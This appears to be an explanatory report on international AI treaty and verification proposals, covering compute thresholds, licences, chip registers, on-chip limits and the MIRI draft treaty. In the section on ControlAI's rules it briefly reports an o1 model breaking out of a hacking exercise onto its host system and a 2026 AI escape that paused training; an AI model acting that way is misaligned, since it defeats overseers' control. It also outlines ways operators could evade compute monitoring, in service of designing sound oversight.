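- **AI that improves AI.** The rule covers what the plan calls "found systems", which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. GPT-4 could not contribute considerably to building GPT-5, but a company could use AI to transcribe its meetings, and Nvidia could use it to design chips.
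- **AI that can break out of its environment.** Developers would have to show that a system cannot leave the computers and networks assigned to it.
- **Unbounded AI.** Before deployment, a developer must be able to state what a system can and cannot do. This is easy for a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. For a general model, a developer might show that the training data contained no chemistry.

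Inspectors would need much more access to a company to enforce these rules than to enforce a compute cap. A regulator can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and how long they ran. But to find out whether one model had helped to build the next, the regulator would need records of how engineers used AI from day to day, and probably access to their code. Miotti accepted that some cases would be borderline and would leave them to the courts.

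Critics consider the rule against AI improving AI onerous. The definition of found systems was meant to spare ordinary software, but it still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other widely used AI product. Some would drop the rule from the plan because they think any version strict enough to help would be too unpopular to pass. Miotti considers it essential because a system that can improve itself could overcome any other limit. He noted in 2024 that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their companies' models to speed up their work. METR's reviews of automated research at Anthropic suggest that by late 2026 a ban would have meant dismantling established practice.

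The rule on breakout would also have had immediate consequences. Miotti's example was a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model, given a broken hacking exercise, gained access to the system hosting the exercise and started a new environment where it could finish. The more serious incidents of 2026, including the escape that led OpenAI to pause training, would have given a regulator grounds to intervene several times.

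### Licences for developers and data centres

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes that countries first adopt these measures in national law, then agree to an international treaty once enough of them have done so. To advance this plan, the group wrote policy briefs for national lawmakers. The American brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes three licences.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
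|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and checks on customers' identities |
| Application | Developers who build products on a licensed model | A declaration of the purpose and sector, and a new review if a change makes the model more capable |

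About 100 H100s at full speed provide 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. They would cost roughly $3 million at the 2025 price, so the compute licence would apply to far more than the largest companies. A site of that size would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The gap between the two thresholds is a safety margin, because the regulator would know about sites that a developer might combine, even if each was far too small to train a frontier model alone.

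The brief restricts computation less than the 2023 treaty does. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty would ban, would need no training licence under the brief. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could go ahead if the developer satisfied the regulator. The brief's prohibitions on dangerous capabilities would apply to models of every size, so the regulator could still act against a small model, but it would first have to discover what the model could do, and the tests for that are unreliable.

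In the American brief, a board of experts would set the thresholds and could order developers to shut down dangerous models or applications. Under ControlAI's general brief, written for any country, the regulator could also revoke a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it under criminal law. *A Narrow Path* goes further, allowing national regulators to stop a training run or a whole project, have teams dismissed and individuals prosecuted, and in extreme cases dissolve a company and auction its assets.

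The briefs are much vaguer about how the regulator would detect problems. It would monitor development through the licensing process, which would give it the applicant's plans, hardware records and customer checks. Neither the American nor the general version describes site visits or access to code and model weights. The regulator would learn a good deal from honest applications, but it could detect a hidden training run mainly through the compute licence, and only if the data centre kept accurate records.

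### The international agency in Phase 1

Governments have no reason to trust a rival country's regulator, so Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* supplements national licensing with an international agency similar to the IAEA. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the agency would track stocks of computing power and verify that each country has a licensing system and enforces the safety conditions. States would also be able to monitor one another. Miotti compared chips to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track.

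The agency would need much more access for some tasks than for others. It could count chips by inspecting buildings and sales records, and check that a licensing system exists by reading laws and interviewing officials. But to confirm that a country enforces the rule against AI improving AI, it would have to see the same internal company work that the national regulator sees, or else accept the regulator's word.

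Sanctions would also work differently at the international level, because no agency can shut down a country the way a national regulator can shut down a company. The IAEA refers serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action, and a similar body for AI would face the same obstacle.

Phase 1 also includes a joint research project, GUARD, which revives part of the MAGIC idea. Countries would work together on safe AI while the ban restrained competitors, and a place in the project would be an incentive to join the treaty. The arguments for and against an exempt laboratory apply to GUARD to the extent that it is allowed to train systems forbidden to others.

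On the podcast, Miotti also faced the objection that a body able to restrain everyone on Earth would amount to authoritarian control. He replied that people already accept that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and that delay would make surveillance worse. As long as dangerous AI needs large data centres, governments can control it by watching a few sites. Once it is on computers everywhere, they could control it only by invading people's privacy far more widely. This is a serious argument for acting early, although it assumes the rules would stay confined to large sites as training became cheaper.

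### Can national regulators be independent?

*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators that are adequately independent of political decision-making. In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited participants to look for weaknesses in the plan. One participant compared the plan with Chinese regulatory practice and concluded that regulators would lack this independence in China, the country whose membership may matter most.

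Chinese regulators work inside a centralised political system and face pressure from the central government, local governments and favoured companies. An attempt in the early 2000s to regulate the power sector independently ran into such pressure. So far the authorities have enforced AI rules through selective campaigns that follow political priorities. The critique describes a hypothetical gradual failure, in which a regulator overlooks one under-reported training run, then accepts a manipulated test, and finally ignores or assists a forbidden project.

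Local officials could undermine even a committed national government, because their careers depend on growth and investment. Between 2013 and 2017, authorities in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected their industries from a national clean-air plan by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. Local officials could protect AI companies and data centres in a similar way. Anhui province, for instance, strongly backs the AI company iFlytek.

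A company could also evade the rules by training several models below the licensing threshold on grey-market chips, passing a basic audit, and then merging the models into a more capable system. This could happen in any country, but according to the critique it is more likely in China, where competition is fierce and liability is weak.

The critic did not rule out an agreement with China, and thought the United States and its leading companies might be the greater obstacle. The critic proposed requiring competence and outside verification instead of relying on independence. China's civil nuclear sector offers a precedent, since IAEA inspectors work there alongside regulators who belong to ministries under Communist Party leadership. An AI treaty could likewise provide for central inspection teams and offer equipment and training, which would also let international staff observe local practice.

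ControlAI's briefs for the US and Britain show that independence is difficult there too. The American brief proposes a bipartisan commission, but suggests that fees from the companies it regulates could fund it and allows that Congress might leave it inside a government department. The British brief would place the "independent" regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the industry.

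Phase 1 answers part of the criticism, because an international agency would check the national regulators and rival states would watch each other. But national regulators would carry most of the burden during Phase 0, before those checks were fully in place. A reviewer of another competition entry, Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), noted a related weakness, that the treaty in Phase 0 gives states too little incentive to join. China, for example, has reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips, because it wants to keep its access to them. As its own chip industry catches up, it will have less to lose by leaving the treaty.

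### ControlAI's position in 2026

Miotti now campaigns for an outright global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. He argued for it in February 2026 on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in the episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, and again in a June article in the magazine Persuasion. The article proposes that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home, then work with other countries on a "trust but verify" agreement. By his count, more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada had warned of the danger and called for binding limits.

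The article proposes lighter and more remote monitoring than the earlier plans. Governments would watch the chip supply chain, which runs through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and use satellites to find large data centres. To show that this is feasible, Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used freely available images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, member countries could respond with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. The article gives no compute threshold and does not mention licences or an inspectorate.

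This approach avoids the problem of dependent regulators, since satellites can monitor a country without its government's help. But neither satellites nor supply records can distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work. A ban on superintelligence alone also gives inspectors less to measure than a cap does, because a violation depends on what a system can do, which may become clear only after it is built. The thresholds and licences in ControlAI's briefs were meant to catch projects earlier, and a treaty based on the article would need something similar.

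Miotti concedes that better algorithms and more efficient chips could, within a few years, reduce the resources needed for superintelligence so far that nobody could monitor them. The plan in *A Narrow Path*, however, is meant to last 20 years. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year for just the first ten years, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start could then be trained on a single H100 in about two days.

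## Plans that build the monitoring into the chips

Because politicians can pressure a regulator and companies can mislead one, some researchers would build the limit into AI chips, so that the hardware stops a forbidden training run. They expect this to reduce the need for inspectors and for access to companies' data. Two plans from 2025 rely heavily on the idea. Anthony Aguirre makes the general case in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" in more technical detail.

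Like Miotti, Aguirre compares AI chips to nuclear material, but chips can have safeguards built in, which uranium cannot. Many phones already accept only approved operating systems and are useless to a thief. Similar features in AI chips would let an outside authority set conditions on their use.

Aguirre argues that such a system would not need "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance". Few companies make and operate the most advanced chips, so checking compliance would require the cooperation of only a handful. Oversight could be limited to telemetry (readings the hardware sends automatically), with no direct access to data or models. The monitoring software could be open to inspection, so companies could confirm that it collected nothing else.

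### What the two plans would limit

Aguirre proposes two caps. The first covers all the computation behind a model's output, including training, and would start at 10²⁷ FLOP. The second limits how fast a model may run and would start at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would take nearly four months to reach the first cap. Because the caps cover inference as well as training, a developer could not avoid them by shifting computation between the two.

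Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the speed of about 1,000 H100s. At first they would submit quarterly estimates. Later, each output would carry a cryptographic record of the computation that produced it. The United States and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence, then agree with other countries on how to verify and enforce the caps.

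The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence, but Aguirre concedes that unless they were quite low, they would probably not prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. He relies on regulators and courts to control such systems. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for harm even without proof of fault, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Licensing bodies would judge developers' safety cases. The plan's light monitoring therefore applies to the caps, while the liability and licensing rules would require people to examine the systems closely.

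Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a ceiling, but leave the figure to a panel of experts, who would lower it when a new model matched an earlier one's performance with less computation. They reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because tests can miss unknown dangers, but would use them to adjust the ceiling.

Their plan also includes the larger register. Each high-performance AI chip would get a cryptographic identity at the factory, and a central database would record its owner, location, transfers and declared use. Chipmakers would report their output and sales. Governments would set production quotas, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. Cloud companies would record the identities and intended projects of large customers.

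Al Ramiah and colleagues also keep human inspection. Auditors would review computing logs, security and access records at large data centres, and inspectors could make surprise visits. The chips would do part of the inspectors' work, mainly measuring computation and stopping it at the limit.

### A licence that runs out

Both plans include chips that need regular permission to keep working. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this offline licensing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware-related mechanisms, including several designs for such licences. In outline, a licence would work like this:

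1. The authority gives the chip an allowance, measured in FLOP or time, which falls as the chip is used.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the operator requests a new licence. The chip supplies a fresh random number for the request, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the licence with a secret key.
4. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key fixed in its circuits and renews the allowance. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down, in one design to 1% of its normal performance.

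An operator could bring in the licence on a storage device, so the method would work even in a data centre with no internet connection. Intel's "On Demand" service, which unlocks extra features on server processors after purchase, is a commercial precedent.

The simplest version changes only the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. A well-funded owner might alter the firmware or forge a licence. To make this harder, one design Ansari describes spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. Ten thousand circuits, with about 40,000 transistors each, would add about half a percent to the H100's 80 billion transistors.

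The authority would learn from the renewals how much computation each chip had done, but not what it was for. If 10,000 H100s shared a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, each would perform only 10²¹ FLOP, the same as a chip answering customers' questions at full speed for 12 days. To detect the run, the authority would have to know which chips were working together.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose eventually addressing this with tamper-proof FLOP caps. A small supervising processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, would monitor every instruction and data transfer. Whenever the chip passed on an intermediate result, the supervising processor would attach a receipt recording how much computation had gone into it. The system could add up the receipts from the start of training and halt the run before the model's total exceeded the cap. A cap that counted each chip's computation separately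 would be easier to evade, because a developer could divide a large run into smaller tasks.

A national regulator or treaty body would issue the licences and could therefore switch the chips off. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that it might refuse renewal if someone moved a chip to a prohibited country, the owner was linked to a barred organisation, or new export rules applied. Aguirre points out that with small allowances, operators would need new licences almost continuously. The authority could then turn off a model by withholding the next licence.

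### Location and connections

A location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. If it takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal could make a longer round trip in that time. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key or having another device answer for it.

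Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for this method would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method suits export controls particularly well, since it could show that a chip sold to a buyer in one country had been moved to another. It would also help keep a register accurate, because a chip that stopped responding would prompt questions about where it had gone.

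A location check does not show what a chip is doing or who is renting it, so a company training a forbidden model in its own registered data centre would pass every check. The chips would also need a connection to the servers, and the operators of isolated military sites would probably refuse one.

A location check alone cannot stop a chip from running. Some designs add "region locking", which disables a chip if its location cannot be confirmed. Whoever ran the servers that check location would then share control over whether the chips work, and a long network failure could disable chips whose owners had broken no rule.

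Both plans also discuss limiting which chips can communicate. Aguirre would give each chip a list of others it may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster. Such a cap would have been a strong barrier when large training runs needed very fast links between all their chips, but it is becoming weaker. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research at Google DeepMind that achieved similar model performance with about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

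### Proof of what was trained

Attested training would give the authority a cryptographic record of how a developer made a model. Aguirre wants the record to prove which code and data the developer used and how much computation the training took.

One way to produce such proof is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and notes which data it used between them. A checker then picks a saved copy, repeats the training from there and sees whether the result matches the next copy. Ansari describes a version for regulators in which the chip's firmware would save the copies and compute a short fingerprint of each, called a hash. A hash does not reveal the weights, but any change to them produces a different hash. Inspectors would collect these records from a sample of chips and compare them with the training run the developer declared.

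Repeating the training requires the weights, data and code, which are a company's most valuable secrets. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could confirm the result without revealing them, but such proofs are too inefficient for training runs of this size. The proposed compromise is a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. Aguirre's assurance that monitors need no direct access to data or models is convincing when they only count FLOP. It is harder to maintain here, because somebody would have to build the neutral cluster and guard the secrets inside it.

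The sealed supervising processor could avoid this problem by recording the computation as it happened. It could also help prove that a chip had not done forbidden work, by accounting for everything the chip did. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. According to Ansari, the designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect the first versions to be less secure and support simpler rules.

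The authority could use a good record to determine how much computation had gone into a model and whether the training matched the declaration, but not whether the model was dangerous or whether the developer had trained another one on hidden chips.

The record alone could not stop a chip, although an authority might require it before renewing a licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose model locking, in which chips would encrypt the weights and the developer would need a key from an oversight body to release the model or move it elsewhere. This would give the authority power over finished models as well as chips. But the developer could still use the model internally, so model locking would do little to stop a company from using its own AI to speed up research.

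### What works in 2026

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has working prototypes or products, and a "near-term" mechanism is one that engineers could build without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. A mechanism is "speculative" if nobody has a clear way to build it.

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | Main gap |
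|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Chip register | Near-term | Secure identification of each chip |
| Location checks | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Protection against large-scale spoofing |
| Renewable licences | Near-term using existing security features; requires R&D to withstand hostile states | Protection against a state that has the chips in its hands |
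| On-chip FLOP counting | Requires R&D | A tamper-resistant prototype |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Secure and efficient methods |
| Built-in limits on connections | Speculative | Chips designed with such limits |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | A prototype, and rules for managing the keys |

The most mature monitoring methods are largely those that monitoring built into chips was meant to make less necessary. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and cloud companies keep detailed billing records. Software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. It did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

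Aguirre wrote in 2025 that the relevant chips already had the features needed for a first version, which is partly true. The H100 counts its own operations, has secret keys built in at the factory and can check that its firmware is genuine. But its counters were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. The studies Ansari reviewed also found that the H100's secure mode did not yet work across several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands. A first version might therefore be good enough for cooperative companies but not for a government trying to cheat.

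Protecting a chip from its owner is difficult. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's system for protecting data inside its processors. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering instead of trying to make tampering impossible, and compares this with the IAEA's approach to nuclear material. This standard is more realistic, but someone would still have to inspect the equipment for signs of tampering.

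Estimates of how long the work would take depend on how secure the result must be. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite estimates of less than a year for firmware-based licences, one to five years for model locking, and several years for the sealed supervisor. For full on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, and another four years before enough chips had it. If the leading chip companies had started in April 2026, the system would be in place between late 2031 and early 2034.

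That may be too late for the danger the plans are meant to address. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Ansari adds that chipmaking may become less concentrated while the technology is being developed, which would require more manufacturers to cooperate. Engineers might save time by adding secure modules to existing chips, but someone would have to find those chips first.

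*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers trying to shorten the wait. The hardware firm Amodo, one of the companies involved, describes the work in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices on the network cables record the traffic, so that a checker can repeat some of the computation and see whether it matches what the operator declared. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been erased.

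A second company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring methods there, controls the test plan, and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's account includes no results from either project, so it does not show how well the equipment would resist a determined state.

Amodo's network devices sit outside the chip, so operators could use them with existing hardware. But somebody would have to install the devices, protect them and make sure that no cable bypassed them. With the devices in place, inspectors would need to see less, though they would still have to enter the building.

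Interest in the field is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May to discuss how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. But nacicankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that work on technical demonstrations is still at an early stage, held back by shortages of talent, funding and coordination.

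For now, a treaty would need methods other than on-chip monitoring. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. The MIRI draft also relies on inspectors until the monitoring hardware matures.

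Governments may also be able to verify a complete ban on training in monitored data centres before they can verify the caps in these two plans, which would allow some training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes checks that a data centre is running only permitted models from checks that its training stays within agreed limits. Both plans need the second kind, which is arguably harder and may take engineers longer to develop, while a complete ban would need only the first.

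### The power to switch chips off

When an inspector reports a violation, a government has to decide how to respond, whereas chips that need a renewable licence stop unless the authority renews it. People at a data centre would notice an inspector's visit, but might at first mistake a missing licence for a technical fault. Every job on the affected chips would stop, so a hospital renting some of them could lose its image-analysis software because of another customer's forbidden training run.

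Hardware controls could therefore reveal less to an authority than inspectors would, while giving it more power to act. A company worried mainly about theft of its secrets might welcome this. A government that depended on imported chips might prefer inspectors, because it could expel them and keep its data centres running.

Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown to be political. Whoever controlled it would gain leverage that many states would find unacceptable. For example, a country in control could threaten to withhold licences during an unrelated trade dispute. The signing keys would also be an obvious target for hackers, since a thief could use them to license forbidden work.

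Supporters can reply that this power also makes the method effective. A chip without a valid licence would stop even if the United States or China vetoed action in the UN Security Council. That could matter in a breakout, when sanctions might take months to have any effect. An automatic stop would also be less dangerous than a military strike on a data centre.

Sharing control of the switch might make it more acceptable, but the voting rule would be crucial. One proposal would require all or a majority of a chosen group of governments to approve each operating licence. If approval had to be unanimous, any one government could stop every chip by refusing to sign. If shutting chips down required unanimity instead, a government that was cheating could protect its own data centres. A majority rule avoids both problems, but a state that expected to be outvoted would have little reason to join.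 Nobody has designed such a system in detail. For joint approval of training runs, Ansari's unresolved questions include who should sign and how to respond if a signature is missing.

A fixed FLOP cap would leave less room for abuse than a licence, because it would stop every run at the same published limit, while an authority could refuse a licence for many other reasons. Al Ramiah and colleagues' description of licensing gives several grounds for refusal but no procedure for appeal. A treaty could limit the grounds, require written reasons and give the operator time to challenge a decision before its chips stopped.

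But under both plans, the limits are expected to change as training methods improve. Lowering a limit set in firmware would require an update. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a governance body authorise updates so that nobody could use one to weaken the controls. That body could also use an update to tighten the controls, so it would hold much of the power that a fixed cap was supposed to remove.

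## The MIRI draft: registering chips and watching how they are used

Under the MIRI draft, governments would find existing AI chips, gather them in declared buildings and keep inspectors there until better tools were ready, so monitoring would not depend on chips that have yet to be built. Governments would also stop large training runs before anyone had shown the runs to be dangerous, which is the main difference from the conditional treaty. Article IV limits training, Article V covers existing chips, Article VI covers new ones, and Article VII covers how chips are used. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would coordinate the work under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China.

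### Why halt before danger is proven

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Governments already impose strict rules on risks hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry.

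The case for acting early is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, so a government that waits for a warning may receive it only after the dangerous system exists. By then its inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training, so they would need to know what users ask of a model. Delay also lets AI chips spread more widely. Large secret government data centres probably do not exist yet, but Scher and colleagues expect that states may build them once they grasp the military importance of ASI.

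Part of this argument depends on what models could do in August 2025, when the drafters wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so governments could let them keep running. METR has found that Anthropic's models may since have crossed a warning threshold for automated research. This suggests that time is short, but it also weakens the case for a plan that mostly leaves inference alone. When Scher and colleagues republished the draft in July 2026, the abstract still described it as technically sufficient "if implemented today".

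Some AI companies hope that AI will solve the alignment problem, in which case a brief pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues consider relying on this a gamble. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems doing the research would also have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they designed the draft to last for decades if necessary. They accept that the world would forgo useful AI in the meantime, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the pause would be costly for industry and financial markets.

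A sceptic could object that if nobody can predict when a model becomes dangerous, nobody can say where the limit belongs, and a cautious guess may forbid a great deal of harmless work. The drafters concede that their numbers are guesses. They would prefer to limit models by capability, but an inspector cannot measure that before training, whereas the amount of computation is known in advance.

### Why existing chips matter

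Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the total. They are responding to plans that track only new chips, on the theory that factories produce so many that the old ones will soon make up a small share. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one data centre could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours.

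Asking owners to declare their chips would be easier politically, but the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding chips back. Remote checks do not solve this problem, because the owner of a hidden chip can decline the software update that would reveal its location. Inspectors therefore have to find the chips before they can verify anything about them.

### What a developer would have to do

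Article IV divides training runs by size, and treats further training of a finished model (post-training) more strictly.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Post-training, 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the CTB grants an exemption |

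The ban would start below the level that leading developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below existing levels, since it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The MIRI draft is less strict because it does not require existing models to be destroyed. Developers have openly released the weights of many large models, and no government could recall them, so the draft permits their use but limits how far anyone may modify them. For this reason, it sets a lower threshold for post-training, which also covers any further training of models that predate the agreement.

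For training runs between 10²² FLOP and the ban threshold, a developer would need permission before starting. Its government would give the CTB all the training code, an estimate of the computation and supervised access to all the training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse or ask for changes. During training, the developer could make only small modifications that the CTB had approved beforehand. The CTB could ask for copies of the finished model and of earlier versions at intervals, and could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

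The inspectors would also check the code against a list of permitted techniques. Any method not on the list would be forbidden in a monitored run, even if nobody had shown it to be harmful. The list is partly a way to check compliance with the draft's research limits, since a new technique in a company's code would suggest that somebody had done restricted research. It would be harder for an inspector to recognise a disguised innovation in thousands of lines of code. In his talk on the treaty, Scher acknowledged the difficulty of telling benign AI work from dangerous work.

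Few companies would welcome this much access. The data might include medical records, trade secrets or banking information protected by law. The draft requires access logs and safeguards against copying, and it bars inspectors from taking storage devices out of the building. These measures make files harder to copy, but an inspector who has read the code will still remember how it works. The CTB would also share information about every declared run with the United States and China. A French or Indian company training a modest model would thus reveal its work to the two countries where its strongest competitors are based.

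Exemptions could loosen the rules for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the CTB's director considers safe. Exempted projects might get a presumption of approval, or permission to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as aimed at superintelligence, so a company could not defend itself by arguing that its model was meant only to translate documents.

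Monitoring training runs would also let the CTB detect improvements in training methods that occurred despite the research limits. If models of the same size kept becoming more capable, the CTB could lower the thresholds.

### What sixteen H100s can do

The limits on training depend on the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, which Scher and colleagues checked against both training thresholds.

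An H100's speed of 990 trillion operations a second is for 16-bit numbers. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which developers can also use for training, but the drafters assume only 50% utilisation. The halving cancels the doubling, which leaves 990 trillion useful operations a second for each chip. For 16 chips:

- Combined speed: 16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
- Time to 10²² FLOP: 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
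- Time to 10²⁴ FLOP: 100 times as long, or two years

A person with 16 unregistered H100s could therefore reach the monitored band in a week, but would have to run them continuously for two years to reach the banned level. The MIRI draft calls this "somewhat impractical", which seems fair, since the chips would be well out of date by then.

The hardware limit gives much weaker protection against post-training than against training a large new model. By the same calculation, sixteen H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Someone could therefore break the post-training ban by downloading a large open model and training it further on hardware that nobody monitors, though the chips' memory would restrict which models they could handle.

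The draft also closes a gap in the 2023 treaty, which counts only operations on 32-bit numbers. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would count operations both in the format the developer used and as their 16-bit equivalent, then take the higher figure, so a developer could not escape the cap by switching to shorter numbers.

Any set of chips above the 16-H100 threshold is a covered chip cluster if the chips are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Chips in the same place count even if they aren't connected. One of the draft's examples is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s, so three research groups on different floors could form a covered cluster without ever sharing a computation.

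A single server with newer chips can exceed the limit of 16 H100s. Nvidia rates its B200, the H100's successor, at about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A server with eight B200s performs about 18,000 trillion, compared with 15,840 trillion for 16 H100s, so it counts as roughly 18 H100-equivalents. MIRI describes the limit as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, but a less wealthy laboratory could now exceed it by buying one such server.

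Consumer hardware makes the boundary harder to draw. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s correspond to between 48 and 160 such machines, which a design school might have in one building. Whether those machines would count depends on the definition of an AI chip. The draft includes graphics processors and other hardware that could be adapted for AI, but leaves the definition to a technical annex. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their study of verification and leave to later research whether such cards could be used to break an agreement.

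The MIRI draft says the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to drop to about five after the first year to block the same capabilities. But each reduction would apply to more owners whose clusters are harder to find.

### The register and the rules for moving chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find every covered cluster on its territory, place it in a declared facility and submit a register to the CTB. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and any serial numbers, along with the equipment that connects them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days.

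Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay in place and in private hands, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Smaller clusters would often have to move, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer subsidised electricity in return, or buy the chips outright. The drafters suggest that the US government might use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to pay compensation.

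The declared sites would also have to be few enough and close enough to inspect. The draft suggests, for example, that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country had too many sites, the CTB could order it to merge some. Concentration is also meant to make it easier for other states to watch the chips, and to disable them if the government tried to break out of the agreement. A government that feared an attack would therefore have a reason to keep its chips scattered.

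Every planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country, would require 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval. Inspectors could watch the chips being loaded and received. In an emergency, the owner could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable. Broken chips would stay registered and be treated as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could declare working chips broken and sell them. Nobody could salvage parts without permission.

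Chips outside covered clusters face much lighter rules. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone assembled a new cluster, but they would not have to register each chip. The draft would forbid owners to split a cluster to escape the rules or rotate chips among sites to confuse inspectors. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration for every chip outside a cluster but decided against it, partly because they expect few powerful ones to remain outside clusters.

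### New chips from the factory

Article VI would extend the tracking to new chips, from fabrication to installation in a declared cluster. Monitors would track both processors and memory, then the testing, packaging and assembly. If they could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

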